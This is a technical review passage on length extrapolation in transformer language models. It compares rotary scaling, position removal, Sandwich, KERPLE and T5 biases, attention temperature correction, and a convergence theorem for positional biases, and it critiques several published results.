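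Perplexity can start to rise earlier than that. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) uses as a baseline a transformer with 123 million parameters, trained on 4,000-token sequences. The transformer used YaRN with a factor that grew with the test length. Its loss on books began to rise after 8,000 tokens and reached 4.415 (a perplexity of 83) at 128,000. A recurrent model, which carries a fixed-size memory forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens, reached 3.518 (a perplexity of 34) after training on the same data. Jiang presents this as an illustration, not a general comparison of the two architectures.

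Further training on long texts extends the range much more, but a limit remains. Li and colleagues raised the base of Llama 3 8B from 500,000 to 10 million and trained it on 64,000-token sequences. By the same calculation as before, 27 of its 64 pairs still do not complete a full turn at that length, so they used YaRN for anything longer. The model averaged 38.8 at 64,000 tokens, 28.6 at 128,000 and 14.4 at 256,000 on the three kinds of task available at every length (summarization, question answering and recall). Their own method, which gradually suppresses the slowest pairs, scored 47.9, 40.7 and 28.5 with the same training. It also improved results within the training length, so not all of the gain can come from removing unseen angles.

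### Removing positions after training

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) that slowing the rotation cannot fully work without more training. Some pairs of dimensions do not complete a full rotation within the training length. Any such method has to slow these pairs by a factor of at least s, the ratio of the new length to the training length, to keep their angles within the range seen in training. But heads that match content rely on those pairs, so slowing them changes the scores of distant tokens.

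They therefore train a model with rotary positions, remove the positions from every layer, and continue training briefly at the original length. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 14 billion tokens with positions and 2 billion without. Within the training length, its perplexity matched that of a model that kept rotary positions throughout. The next table shows how often different models found hidden facts in texts twice as long as their training sequences.

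| Model | Several facts, asked for together | One fact among many | Several facts under one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotary with position interpolation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotary with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| Rotary with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| No positions from the start (NoPE) | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Positions removed after training | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

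The two models without position encodings can attend to any distance and have no position values that could fall outside the training range. Both did better than the unchanged rotary model on all three tasks, which again points to unseen values as the cause of the sudden failure. Their success rates are still low at only twice the training length, so removing position values did not make extrapolation easy.

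The method also works on existing models. Gelberg and colleagues removed the positional embeddings from Llama 2 7B and trained it on another 20 billion tokens, after which it averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks. The unchanged model averaged 20.0, compared with 19.1 with YaRN and 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling. Part of the improvement could come from the additional training, which the other versions did not get.

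Gelberg and colleagues also report that YaRN behaved much like cropping the text to the training length, because perplexity stayed steady but the model could not use facts further back. Wertheimer and colleagues' results don't fit that comparison, since cropping would have reduced accuracy at 16,000 tokens far more than YaRN did. The two teams used different models and tasks, so the comparison may hold for some models but not all.

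Attention may be unreliable over long distances even when the angles are familiar. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, analyze a single head that prefers one key to another when both are at distance zero. Over a long text, the fast pairs add fluctuations that can reverse this preference at some distances, while the slow pairs barely distinguish neighboring positions. As the text grows, more pairs count as fast. They prove that, under certain conditions, the head cannot both keep its preference stable and tell neighboring positions apart beyond some length. The proof covers one comparison in one head, and a whole model can divide the two jobs among its heads. Some of the weakness can also be repaired without retraining, since adjusting the fast pairs raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and up to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B.

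## Schemes that use text beyond the training length: Sandwich, KERPLE and T5

With some positional schemes, such as Sandwich, KERPLE and the T5 bias (Raffel et al., 2020), a model trained on sequences of 512 tokens makes better predictions when given 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. In all three, the positional bias falls steeply over short distances and slowly or not at all over long ones. Models with these biases have receptive fields much longer than their training sequences, so they are the main challenge to the idea that a model can extrapolate only if its training sequences cover its receptive field.

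### From sinusoidal positions to Sandwich

Chi and colleagues made Sandwich by simplifying the sinusoidal scheme. Of the four terms in a first-layer sinusoidal score, they drop the two that mix a token with a position. They also remove the learned matrices from the purely positional term, which turns it into the inner product of two position vectors:

p_m · p_n = Σ_i [sin(mω_i) sin(nω_i) + cos(mω_i) cos(nω_i)] = Σ_i cos((m − n)ω_i)

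Here ω_i = 10000^(−2i/d̄), and i runs from 1 to d̄/2. The positions now matter only through their distance. Chi and colleagues set d̄ to 128, which gives 64 cosines, after finding that smaller and larger values worked less well. The sum has its maximum of 64 at distance zero. They subtract this maximum and divide by a ratio h that differs between heads:

b(m − n) = (Σ_i cos((m − n)ω_i) − d̄/2) / h

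In a model with 12 heads, h runs from 2/3 to 8 in equal steps. The formula has no learned parameters. Chi and colleagues write that they add the bias after the softmax, and Schröder and colleagues repeat this. That would make most attention weights negative, so Chi and colleagues presumably add it to the scaled scores just before the softmax.

The bias is close to a logarithm because the wavelengths of the cosines form a geometric sequence, with 16 cosines for each factor of ten. At any given distance, the cosines with much shorter wavelengths roughly cancel out, while those with much longer wavelengths stay near 1. Each tenfold increase in distance moves about 16 more cosines into the group that cancels, which lowers the bias by about 2 when h = 8. For that ratio, Chi and colleagues fitted the curve

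b(D) ≈ −0.825 · log(1 + D) − 0.8

where D is the distance and the logarithm is natural. The constant −0.8 has no effect, because the softmax cancels any number added to every score. The next table compares the penalty from this curve with the penalty in ALiBi's flattest head.

| Distance | ALiBi, slope 1/256 | Sandwich, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 512 | 2 | 5.9 |
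| 2,048 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 8.2 |

Sandwich penalizes nearby tokens more than this ALiBi head does, but its penalty grows more and more slowly with distance. Between distances of 512 and 8,192 tokens, Sandwich's penalty grows by 2.3, which reduces a token's weight to about a tenth. The ALiBi head's penalty grows by 30 over the same range, which reduces the weight to almost nothing.

### KERPLE and the T5 bins

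In KERPLE, the model learns how quickly the bias falls. Chi, Ramadge and colleagues (2022), in *KERPLE*, tested two main forms:

logarithmic: b(D) = −r_1 · log(1 + r_2 D)

power: b(D) = −r_1 · D^(r_2), with r_2 at most 2

Each head learns its own positive r_1 and r_2 and uses them in every layer, so a model with 12 heads has 24 such parameters. The power form with r_2 = 1 is ALiBi with a learned slope. Sandwich's fitted curve is the logarithmic form with r_1 = 0.825 and r_2 = 1.

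Both forms are conditionally positive definite kernels. For the KERPLE biases, this means −b behaves like a squared distance between points in some space, possibly one with many dimensions. Adding a large enough constant to b turns it into an inner product, like q_m · k_n, and the softmax cancels the constant.

Not every bias in this family extrapolates. With a Gaussian bias, r_1 · exp(−r_2 D²), perplexity on arXiv papers rose from 6.73 at 512 tokens to 220 at 8,192. The Gaussian is flat at long distances, while the logarithmic bias keeps falling. Of the two main forms, logarithmic and power, the logarithmic one had lower or equal perplexity at every length tested, and later comparisons use it under the name KERPLE. In the trained models, several heads with the logarithmic bias had nearly flat curves, while the power biases quickly became very negative as distance increased.

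The T5 bias sorts distances into 32 bins, and each head learns one number per bin. In a model that only looks backward, the bin for distance D is

D, if D < 16

min(31, 16 + ⌊16 · log(D/16) / log(128/16)⌋), if D ≥ 16

Distances up to 15 each have their own bin, and after that the bins get wider. The formula in *KERPLE* leaves out the "16 +", which would put a distance of 20 in the same bin as a distance of 1. *On the Generalizability of Transformer Models to Code Completions of Different Lengths* (2025) describes all distances beyond 128 as sharing a bin, but by the formula the last bin starts at 113. The learned biases can rise or fall with distance, but the bias is constant from 113 tokens on.

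All three schemes therefore give a token 1,000 positions back nearly the same bias as one 1,500 back, and T5 gives both exactly the same bias. How much attention a distant token receives then depends largely on its content.

### Results on three kinds of text

Chi and colleagues trained a model with each scheme on sequences of 512 tokens for 50,000 steps, with five random seeds. The table gives average perplexities on the same final tokens. "Better" and "worse" mark results that differ significantly from Sandwich's at the same length (paired t-test, 5% level).

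| Text | Test length | Sandwich | ALiBi | KERPLE | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 512 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 5.22 | 5.16 (better) |
| arXiv | 2,048 | 5.02 | 5.58 (worse) | 4.83 (better) | 4.92 (better) |
| arXiv | 8,192 | 5.28 | 5.58 (worse) | 4.90 (better) | 6.74 (worse) |
| GitHub | 512 | 2.88 | 2.83 | 2.81 (better) | 2.76 (better) |
| GitHub | 2,048 | 2.69 | 3.01 (worse) | 2.65 (better) | 2.65 |
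| GitHub | 8,192 | 2.79 | 3.01 (worse) | 2.75 | 3.68 (worse) |
| OpenWebText2 | 512 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 (better) | 22.6 (better) |
| OpenWebText2 | 2,048 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 21.9 (better) | 23.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 8,192 | 24.7 | 23.5 (better) | 22.3 (better) | 38.6 (worse) |

On arXiv papers and code, Sandwich's perplexity falls up to 2,048 tokens and then rises, losing some or all of the gain. On web text, its lowest perplexity is 23.0 at 1,024 tokens, and by 8,192 it does worse than ALiBi. KERPLE is the only scheme with a lower perplexity at 8,192 tokens than at 512 on all three datasets. T5 has the lowest or tied-lowest perplexity at 512 tokens but the highest at 8,192.

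Chi and colleagues warn against comparing KERPLE and T5 with the other two schemes, because their learned parameters can adapt to each dataset. This is a reason not to rank the schemes, but it doesn't affect comparing each scheme with itself at different lengths, which is the comparison that matters for coverage.

The significance tests compare different schemes at the same length, so they do not show whether Sandwich's drop from 5.27 to 5.02 between lengths is larger than chance. The standard deviation across seeds is about 0.33 at both lengths, although the shared test tokens should cancel much of it. One significance mark in the published results must be wrong, because it labels Sandwich as significantly better than ALiBi on GitHub at 512 tokens, where Sandwich's perplexity is higher. The table above omits that mark.

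The *KERPLE* paper had already tested most of these schemes with the same architecture, training length and number of steps, but on non-overlapping segments. ALiBi's perplexity on GitHub code fell from 3.42 at 512 tokens to 3.04 at 8,192 in that test, but rose when Chi and colleagues scored only final tokens. The same group got opposite trends with the two protocols, which supports the view that the early token curse explains the disagreement with Qin and colleagues. KERPLE improves under both protocols, but its gain on arXiv papers shrinks from 1.06 points to 0.32 when only final tokens are scored.

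The rotary results on GitHub don't fit this pattern. The two papers report identical perplexities and standard deviations at 1,024 tokens and above, which would be very unlikely if their protocols differed. Chi and colleagues probably copied these figures from the earlier paper, in which case the figures come from non-overlapping segments.

### Comparison with a 512-token window

Lower perplexity on longer texts suggests that older text helps, and *KERPLE* tests this more specifically. It measures perplexity at each position in 4,096-token segments of GitHub code, which separates the poorly predicted early tokens from the rest. It then repeats the measurement with KERPLE's attention restricted to the latest 512 tokens. Both versions can use the same trained model because the training sequences were 512 tokens long, so this window would have cut nothing off during training.

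Past position 512, the unrestricted model has lower perplexity than the windowed one, and its perplexity keeps falling to the end of the segment, so direct attention to older tokens helps. The comparison may understate how much older text helps in total, since the windowed model can still pass information from layer to layer. T5 also does better than the windowed model at first, but performs about the same after position 3,000. ALiBi does worse than the windowed model at almost every position.

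In segments of 16,384 tokens, the unrestricted KERPLE model still beats its windowed version at most positions, while T5's perplexity explodes.

Coverage does not easily explain why the windowed model, with a theoretical receptive field of 6,133 tokens, outperforms ALiBi on code. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, models with plain windows of 120 tokens or more collapsed on arXiv papers and web text. They did not run their window and slope experiments on code, so either the data or the logarithmic bias could explain the difference.

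### Improvement without coverage

Chi and colleagues also measured gradients for Sandwich when it predicted the 2,048th token of arXiv papers. The most recent 512 tokens carried about 60% of the total gradient. The empirical receptive field, defined as the span that holds 99% of the gradient, is therefore much longer than the training length. KERPLE and T5 show a similar pattern.

Perplexity still falls on texts of this length, so a model can extrapolate without coverage. Chi and colleagues accept this and present Sandwich as the first scheme without learned parameters that actually uses text beyond the training length.

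The result also undermines a graded version of the hypothesis, based on the share of the gradient that falls outside the training length. For Sandwich that share is 40%, but perplexity improves. Any revised hypothesis has to consider how the model uses distant tokens as well as how sensitive it is to them.

### The averaging hypothesis

Chi and colleagues suggest that Sandwich averages over distant tokens. Because these tokens get similar biases, a head can blend many of them into a general summary, and averaging more tokens can reduce noise. They argue that the model learns to do this within its 512 training tokens and then averages over more tokens when the text is longer. In their view, ALiBi cannot learn this because its linear bias falls either so fast that it hides distant tokens or so slowly that the receptive field becomes far too long.

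The evidence is that the plot of Sandwich's cumulative gradient is nearly straight between 256 and 512 tokens before the predicted one, which means that each token in that range contributes about equally. But the plot comes from texts of 2,048 tokens, not sequences of the training length. If it averages over many texts, the straight line could also result from a few important tokens at different distances in each text.

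Retrieval experiments suggest that averaging is at most part of the explanation. Schröder and colleagues' models use logarithmic penalties that are essentially KERPLE's without the learned parameters. The slopes are set so that each head's penalty reaches 9.2 at a chosen distance, up to 8,192 tokens. Beyond the training length, these models scored 0.80 at finding a password in filler text, compared with 0.05 for ALiBi. An average over thousands of tokens would blur a single password, so the heads must be able to pick out individual distant tokens. The slopes also matter, since logarithmic models with ALiBi's default slopes scored 0.55 on this test but did worse than ALiBi at finding a code hidden in a real document.

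#### The later rise in perplexity

On arXiv papers, Sandwich's perplexity rises from 5.02 at 2,048 tokens to 5.15 at 4,096 and 5.28 at 8,192. Chi and colleagues say that averaging over too many tokens brings noise back in. But averaging more equally relevant tokens should reduce noise, so their explanation requires the additional tokens to be less relevant than the nearer ones.

Dilution could explain the rise more simply. In a longer text, the older tokens take weight away from recent ones, which usually matter more for predicting the next token. According to the fitted curve, if all content scores are equal, the flattest Sandwich head puts 72% of its weight on the latest 512 tokens in a text of 2,048 tokens, but 53% in a text of 8,192.

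*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (Lian, 2026) tested the effect of this distant weight by changing the bias of trained models only at distances beyond the training length. In all 30 models, the loss on long texts moved in the direction that dilution predicts.

#### The smoothed variant

Sandwich's bias oscillates slightly around the logarithmic curve. To test whether these oscillations matter, Chi and colleagues trained a version with a smooth logarithmic bias. Its perplexity on arXiv papers was 5.33 at 512 tokens, 5.13 at 1,024, 5.15 at 2,048 and 5.45 at 8,192. On code it was 2.88, 2.70, 2.74 and 2.83 at the same lengths.

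The smooth version also improves at first and then gets worse, so the waves are not what makes Sandwich extrapolate. This is evidence that the logarithmic shape matters, but it doesn't specifically support averaging, because the same shape would also let heads pick out distant tokens by content. Chi and colleagues fitted the trained version's curve only to the 50 nearest distances, so its bias at long distances may differ from Sandwich's.

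#### A cache of 2,048 tokens

Chi and colleagues also tested Sandwich with the 2,048-token limit on stored keys and values that they had tried with ALiBi. Unlike ALiBi, Sandwich got slightly worse at a test length of 4,096. They take this as more evidence that Sandwich uses text beyond its training length, but the results for 2,048-token texts change that interpretation.

| Text | 2,048 tokens in total | 4,096 tokens, no cache limit | 4,096 tokens, cache of 2,048 |
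|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 5.02 | 5.15 | 5.31 |
| GitHub | 2.69 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| OpenWebText2 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 23.9 |

On all three datasets, the model does best when the older 2,048 tokens are missing altogether. The final token can attend directly to the same 2,048 tokens in both the first and last columns. But with the cache, earlier layers have already mixed information from older text into the stored keys and values, and the beginning of the text is no longer visible. One or both of these changes makes the predictions worse.

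The cache test therefore shows that text more than 2,048 tokens back affects Sandwich, but not that this text helps. At 8,192 tokens of web text, the cache lowers perplexity from 24.7 to 24.1, as one would expect if distant text were diluting attention. Sandwich's improvement between 512 and 2,048 tokens is better evidence that it benefits from text beyond its training length.

### Later tests of KERPLE and T5

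Results are mixed for larger models and longer training sequences. In the *KERPLE* paper's own experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and a training length of 512 tokens, KERPLE still beat ALiBi on arXiv papers and code at every longer length tested. On web text, KERPLE's perplexity at 16,384 tokens was 17.8, compared with 16.5 for ALiBi. The *KERPLE* paper attributes the higher perplexity to overfitting of the learned parameters.

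When the same paper doubled the training length of the smaller T5 model to 1,024, the model's perplexity at 16,384 tokens rose from 6.25 to 16.0 on arXiv papers and from 31.4 to 50.8 on web text, but fell slightly on code. Longer training sequences should cover more of the receptive field, so under the coverage explanation perplexity should have fallen on all three datasets, as it did for KERPLE.

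Veisi and colleagues retested the schemes in 2025 with a training length of 1,024. They trained a 24-layer model with 334 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, roughly twelve times as much text as Chi and colleagues' models processed.

| Test length | ALiBi | KERPLE | T5 | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16.79 | 16.70 | 17.26 | 16.89 |
| 2,048 | 16.56 | 16.28 | 38.32 | 38.95 |
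| 4,096 | 16.67 | 16.78 | 244 | 147 |
| 8,192 | 17.23 | 20.32 | 800 | 361 |
| 15,360 | 17.46 | 26.13 | 1,451 | 692 |

KERPLE's perplexity again improves when the test length first doubles, but it rises by more than half by 15 times the training length. On a small Wikipedia corpus, the 6-layer KERPLE model's perplexity stayed between 21.3 and 21.7 from 2,048 to 15,360 tokens, so KERPLE's advantage in extrapolation depends on the model and the data.

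T5 collapses about as quickly as the rotary model in this test, but unseen position values cannot be the reason. T5 puts every distance beyond 112 tokens in the same bin, and it trained on hundreds of such distances in every full-length sequence. In longer texts, only the number of tokens in that bin is new. For the last token, it grows from 911 in a text of 1,024 tokens to 15,247 in a text of 15,360.

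### Why T5's attention flattens

As the last bin fills with more tokens, its share of the softmax weight can grow. Suppose all content scores are equal and the last bin holds 10% of a head's weight in a text of 512 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the bin contains 20 times as many tokens with the same bias, so it would hold 69%.

This is an example of a general property of softmax attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. T5's constant bias does not counteract this. KERPLE's bias can, if its learned exponent is large enough for the sum of the weights before normalization to stay finite as n grows.

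Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, measured the flattening in a pretrained T5 model, Flan-T5-XL. They treated 512 tokens as the training length and tested the model on retrieving the first topic of a long conversation. As the input grew from 512 to about 15,000 tokens, the average weight of the most attended token fell from 0.28 to 0.12. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose from 3.47 to 6.63. This is equivalent to going from even attention over about 32 tokens to even attention over about 760.

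A short calculation gives almost the same increase. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the entropy of a softmax over L tokens is approximately

H ≈ log L − σ²/(2τ²)

The temperature τ, normally 1, divides all the scores before the softmax. If σ stays the same, increasing the length from 512 to 15,000 tokens raises the entropy by log(15,000/512) = 3.4. The measured increase was 3.2 on this task, and 3.6 and 2.9 on two others.

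Lowering the temperature makes differences between scores larger and so concentrates the attention again. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky choose it without further training:

1. Run the model on short sequences at τ = 1 and record the largest attention weight, averaged over all positions, heads and layers.
2. Run it on a few long sequences with temperatures from 1 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.05.
3. Keep the temperature at which the average largest weight is closest to its value on short sequences.

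They also tried two alternatives: matching the entropy, and a simpler rule that depends only on length, τ = log L_tr / log L_ex. Matching the largest weight worked best on most tasks.

On ordinary text, a version of T5-XL adapted for language modeling had a perplexity of 28.3 at 1,024 tokens and over 1,000 at 2,048 and beyond. With the correction, perplexity was 30.2 at 1,024, 36.0 at 2,048, 41.7 at 8,192 and 50.0 at 15,000. Flattening seems to cause most of the increase, since reversing it keeps perplexity far lower. The corrected model still does not extrapolate in the strict sense, because its perplexity rises by two thirds between 1,024 and 15,000 tokens.

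The corrected models can also use the additional text. CodeT5+, a code model with a training length of 768 tokens, found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of code in 0% of trials before the correction and 87% after it. With 4,000 to 5,000 tokens of context, the corrected model predicted the next line of a program exactly in 21.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncorrected model and 19.2% for a model given only the latest 768 tokens.

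These models have an encoder that looks in both directions, unlike the small T5-style models that Chi and colleagues trained in 2022. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky measured the flattening in that encoder. The same mechanism probably operates in the small models, because their last bin fills up in the same way. Applying the correction to the small models would test this directly, and would also test the averaging hypothesis for T5. If lower temperatures removed both the late rise in perplexity and the early gain, the gain would depend on spreading attention widely.

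Using one temperature for the whole model is a crude correction. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows that heads with different tasks spread their attention at different rates as the text grows, and Chi, Fan and Rudnicky found that the flatness of attention varies between layers. Sharpening every head equally can therefore sharpen some too much. In question answering over 30 documents, the correction raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 40% to 46% when the answer was in the tenth document, but lowered the larger Flan-T5-XXL's from 61.2% to 59.1% when the answer was in the last.

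## When a positional bias guarantees a bounded window

T5's bias is constant at long distances, so distant tokens together take a growing share of the attention as the text gets longer. A bias that keeps falling with distance can prevent this if it falls fast enough, and Qin and colleagues worked out how fast. Let b_t be the exponential of the positional bias at distance t, the factor by which the bias multiplies a token's weight before normalization. If the sum b_0 + b_1 + b_2 + … is finite, one attention layer behaves like windowed attention with a finite window. ALiBi meets this condition at any positive slope. A constant bias does not, and neither does a bias with the factors 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because their sum grows without limit.

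Qin and colleagues conclude that a model with a convergent bias is certain to extrapolate, but their theorem does not prove this, because a finite window can still be far longer than the training sequences.

### The proof

The proof assumes that queries, keys and values never exceed some length l. The content scores then stay between −B and B for some number B, however long the text is. Lian points out that this holds in transformers that normalize the vectors entering each attention layer. The argument compares a head's output for the last token with and without the older text:

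1. Let o_all be the output computed from the whole text and o_j the output computed from the latest j tokens only.
2. Let ρ be the share of attention weight on tokens older than the latest j, and o_old the weighted average of their values. Then o_all = (1 − ρ) o_j + ρ o_old, so o_all − o_j = ρ (o_old − o_j).
3. Both averages have length at most l, so the two outputs differ by at most 2lρ.
4. Content scores multiply each weight by a factor between e^(−B) and e^B. Therefore ρ ≤ e^(2B) · (b_j + b_(j+1) + …) / (b_0 + … + b_(j−1)).
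5. If the total is finite, the sum b_j + b_(j+1) + … shrinks to zero as j grows. For any tolerance, some j keeps the difference below it, and the same j works for texts of every length.

In Qin and colleagues' version, the fourth step uses only the upper limit e^B and treats the weights as a single series. But each position has its own query and therefore its own series. Using the lower limit as well closes this gap.

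The guaranteed window can be very large. Suppose content scores range from −5 to 5, which makes e^(2B) about 22,000. To guarantee that older tokens get at most 1% of the weight, ALiBi's flattest head (slope 1/256) needs a window of about 3,700 tokens. With the factors 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the window is about 1.3 million tokens. These are worst cases, in which every old token has the highest possible score and every recent token the lowest.

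### Computing a receptive field from the formula

Without the content scores, the size of the window depends only on the bias, so one can calculate it before training anything. For a small share ε, Qin and colleagues define the field n(ε) as the smallest j for which

b_j + b_(j+1) + … < ε (b_0 + b_1 + b_2 + …)

Their "theoretical receptive field" describes one layer, while the theoretical field of windowed attention (wR) describes the whole stack. "Single-layer field" is a clearer name.

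For ALiBi, the tokens beyond the latest j hold a share of e^(−λj), so the field is

n(ε) = −ln(ε) / λ

Qin and colleagues' other example is one of two biases they designed for the purpose. Its factors are 1/n², where n counts back from 1 at the current token. Replacing the sum with an integral gives a total of about 1 and a remainder of about 1/j after j terms, so n(ε) ≈ 1/ε. The exact total is π²/6, or about 1.64, which reduces the field to roughly 0.61/ε, but it still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

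| Share ε left outside | ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 1% | 1,179 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 608 |
| 0.01% | 2,358 | 6,079 |

Each tenfold cut in ε adds about 590 tokens to the ALiBi field but multiplies the 1/n² field by ten, so which bias has the longer field depends on ε. Qin and colleagues also prove a rule for ranking biases by field length, but it applies only when ε is small enough. By this rule, their other new bias, with the factors exp(−ln² n), has a shorter field than 1/n².

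To check the calculation, they measured the smallest window that held a given share of the attention weight in trained models. They report that the measured and calculated fields follow similar trends for five biases on four datasets. Both sets of plots use rescaled lengths, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the number of tokens. The measured fields come from attention weights in individual layers, so they are not comparable with the gradient-based fields of Chi and colleagues.

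### Testing biases on both sides of the line

Qin and colleagues trained models with their two convergent biases and with two that narrowly fail to converge, 1/n and 1/(n ln n). The sum of 1/(n ln n) has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that its first 9,216 terms, starting from n = 2, add up to only about 3. All the models had a training length of 512 tokens, with 6 layers for WikiText-103 and 12 for Books (novels), GitHub and WikiBook (Wikipedia articles and books). The table gives perplexity at 512 tokens and at 9,216, the longest test length.

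| Bias | WikiText-103 | Books | GitHub | WikiBook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 24.25 → 21.90 | 7.30 → 6.99 | 2.25 → 2.02 | 17.68 → 16.28 |
| exp(−ln² n) | 24.29 → 22.06 | 7.35 → 7.02 | 2.25 → 2.03 | 17.70 → 16.33 |
| ALiBi | 24.22 → 22.12 | 7.28 → 6.98 | 2.25 → 2.05 | 17.64 → 16.33 |
| KERPLE, logarithmic | 24.12 → 21.80 | 7.34 → 7.01 | 2.24 → 2.01 | 17.65 → 16.23 |
| Sandwich | 24.76 → 23.26 | 7.64 → 7.35 | 2.29 → 2.05 | 18.21 → 16.70 |
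| 1/(n ln n) | 24.64 → 27.63 | 7.35 → 10.65 | 2.27 → 16.35 | 17.90 → 133 |
| 1/n | 24.67 → 58.46 | 7.40 → 26.34 | 2.28 → 76.78 | 17.91 → 204 |

The two new convergent biases do about as well as ALiBi and KERPLE, while 1/n and 1/(n ln n) fail on all four datasets. At the training length of 512 tokens, the failing models are at most slightly worse than the others, so testing at that length would not reveal the problem.

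The early token curse probably accounts for much of the improvement in the upper rows. If Qin and colleagues used non-overlapping segments, as their setup suggests, subtracting the contribution of shorter contexts gives a clearer picture. These are the resulting perplexities on WikiText-103, grouped by how many tokens of context each prediction had:

| Bias | 513 to 1,024 | 1,025 to 2,048 | 2,049 to 4,096 | 4,097 to 8,192 |
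|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 21.9 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| exp(−ln² n) | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| ALiBi | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| KERPLE, logarithmic | 21.8 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Sandwich | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 1/(n ln n) | 22.3 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| 1/n | 22.4 | 26.1 | 44.4 | 84.2 |

The results for the first four biases are almost perfectly flat, as expected if the models did not use the additional text. The 1/n model gets worse from about 1,000 tokens on, although its published average at 2,048 tokens (24.80) is still close to its average at 512. Sandwich also gets worse, but slowly.

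The experiment can't show that convergence itself is what matters. Convergence depends on the bias at arbitrarily long distances, and no test went beyond 9,216 tokens. Changing the 1/n bias to −∞ at every greater distance would make its total finite without changing any result in the table.

The tests do compare biases that put different amounts of weight beyond the training length. With equal content scores and a text of 9,216 tokens, the tokens more than 512 positions back hold 0.1% of the weight under 1/n², about 13% under 1/(n ln n) and 30% under 1/n. The perplexities follow the same order. ALiBi's flattest head puts about 14% of its weight there, but the other heads put less. The formulas for 1/n and 1/(n ln n) have no setting that varies between heads, so presumably every head in those models had the same bias and none had a narrow window.

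### Finite windows that are too large

The flattened ALiBi model of Chi and colleagues (Δ = 6) has a convergent bias, but its performance collapses past its training length of 512. Its flattest head has a single-layer receptive field of about 75,000 tokens at ε = 1%, based on the stated slopes. Even if the published figures are for the model with slope 1/256 in every head, that model's bias also converges.

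A single-layer field shorter than the training sequences is not enough to prevent collapse either. When every head has slope 1/64, the field is only 295 tokens, but the model still collapses, probably because twelve such layers can carry information across about 3,500 tokens.

The theorem explains why both models' perplexity levels off at some length, as it does for stacks of hard windows. Convergence ensures this plateau, while coverage concerns how high it is.

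The plateau may also lie beyond any practical length. For factors of the form 1/n^c, the series converges whenever c is greater than 1, but at ε = 1% the single-layer field grows from 61 tokens for c = 2 to about 5,900 for c = 1.5, 57 million for c = 1.25 and 6 × 10^19 for c = 1.1. KERPLE's logarithmic form decays in this way, with an exponent (r_1) that each head learns. Qin and colleagues say they checked a trained KERPLE model and found its exponents above 1. In Lian's smaller models, only 64% of the learned exponents were above 1.

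### Sandwich's infinite total

Sandwich does not satisfy the condition of Qin and colleagues, although they list it among the biases that do. Its bias is a sum of 64 cosines minus 64, all divided by the head's ratio h. Each cosine is at least −1, so the bias is at least −128/h. In the flattest head, where h = 8, the bias is at least −16 and every token contributes at least e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth, so the total over infinitely many distances is infinite. The bias also stops falling on average at distances well beyond the slowest cosine's wavelength of about 63,000 tokens, where all 64 cosines oscillate around zero and the bias averages about −64/h.

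#### The argument in the appendix

Qin and colleagues' proof for Sandwich starts from an upper bound on b_t. They count the cosines whose angle has passed a quarter turn at distance t and treat each as negative from then on, but a cosine returns to 1 after every full turn. Their count also keeps growing with the logarithm of t, although there are only 64 cosines. With Chi and colleagues' settings, the count exceeds 64 at about 15,700 tokens.

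They then apply Raabe's test, a standard check for convergence, to this upper limit, which they call g(t). The test looks at what happens to

t · (g(t) / g(t + 1) − 1)

as t grows. The series converges if this quantity approaches a number greater than 1 and diverges if it approaches a number less than 1. For example, with g(t) = t^(−p) it approaches p, and the sum of t^(−p) is finite when p is greater than 1. Qin and colleagues state the condition the wrong way round, with convergence when the limit is less than 1.

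For Chi and colleagues' Sandwich, the limit is 128 / (2h · ln 10,000), or about 6.95/h. As published, the inequality would therefore hold only for the two flattest heads, with h = 7.33 and h = 8, and fail for the ten that decay fastest. Reversing it gives the sensible ordering but still doesn't prove convergence, because the upper limit is wrong. In a footnote, Qin and colleagues describe their bound as loose and say that it shows convergence only under certain conditions. But no conditions can produce convergence, because any finite sum of cosines is bounded below.

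#### Which heads decay too slowly

At the lengths that researchers have tested, the floor hardly matters, and Sandwich's factors fall roughly like a power of distance. Chi and colleagues' fitted curve gives an exponent of 0.825 for h = 8. The exponent is proportional to 1/h, and the ratio of head k is 2k/3, so head k has an exponent of about

0.825 · 8 / (2k/3) = 9.9/k

| Head k | Ratio h | Exponent |
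|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 7.33 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.83 |

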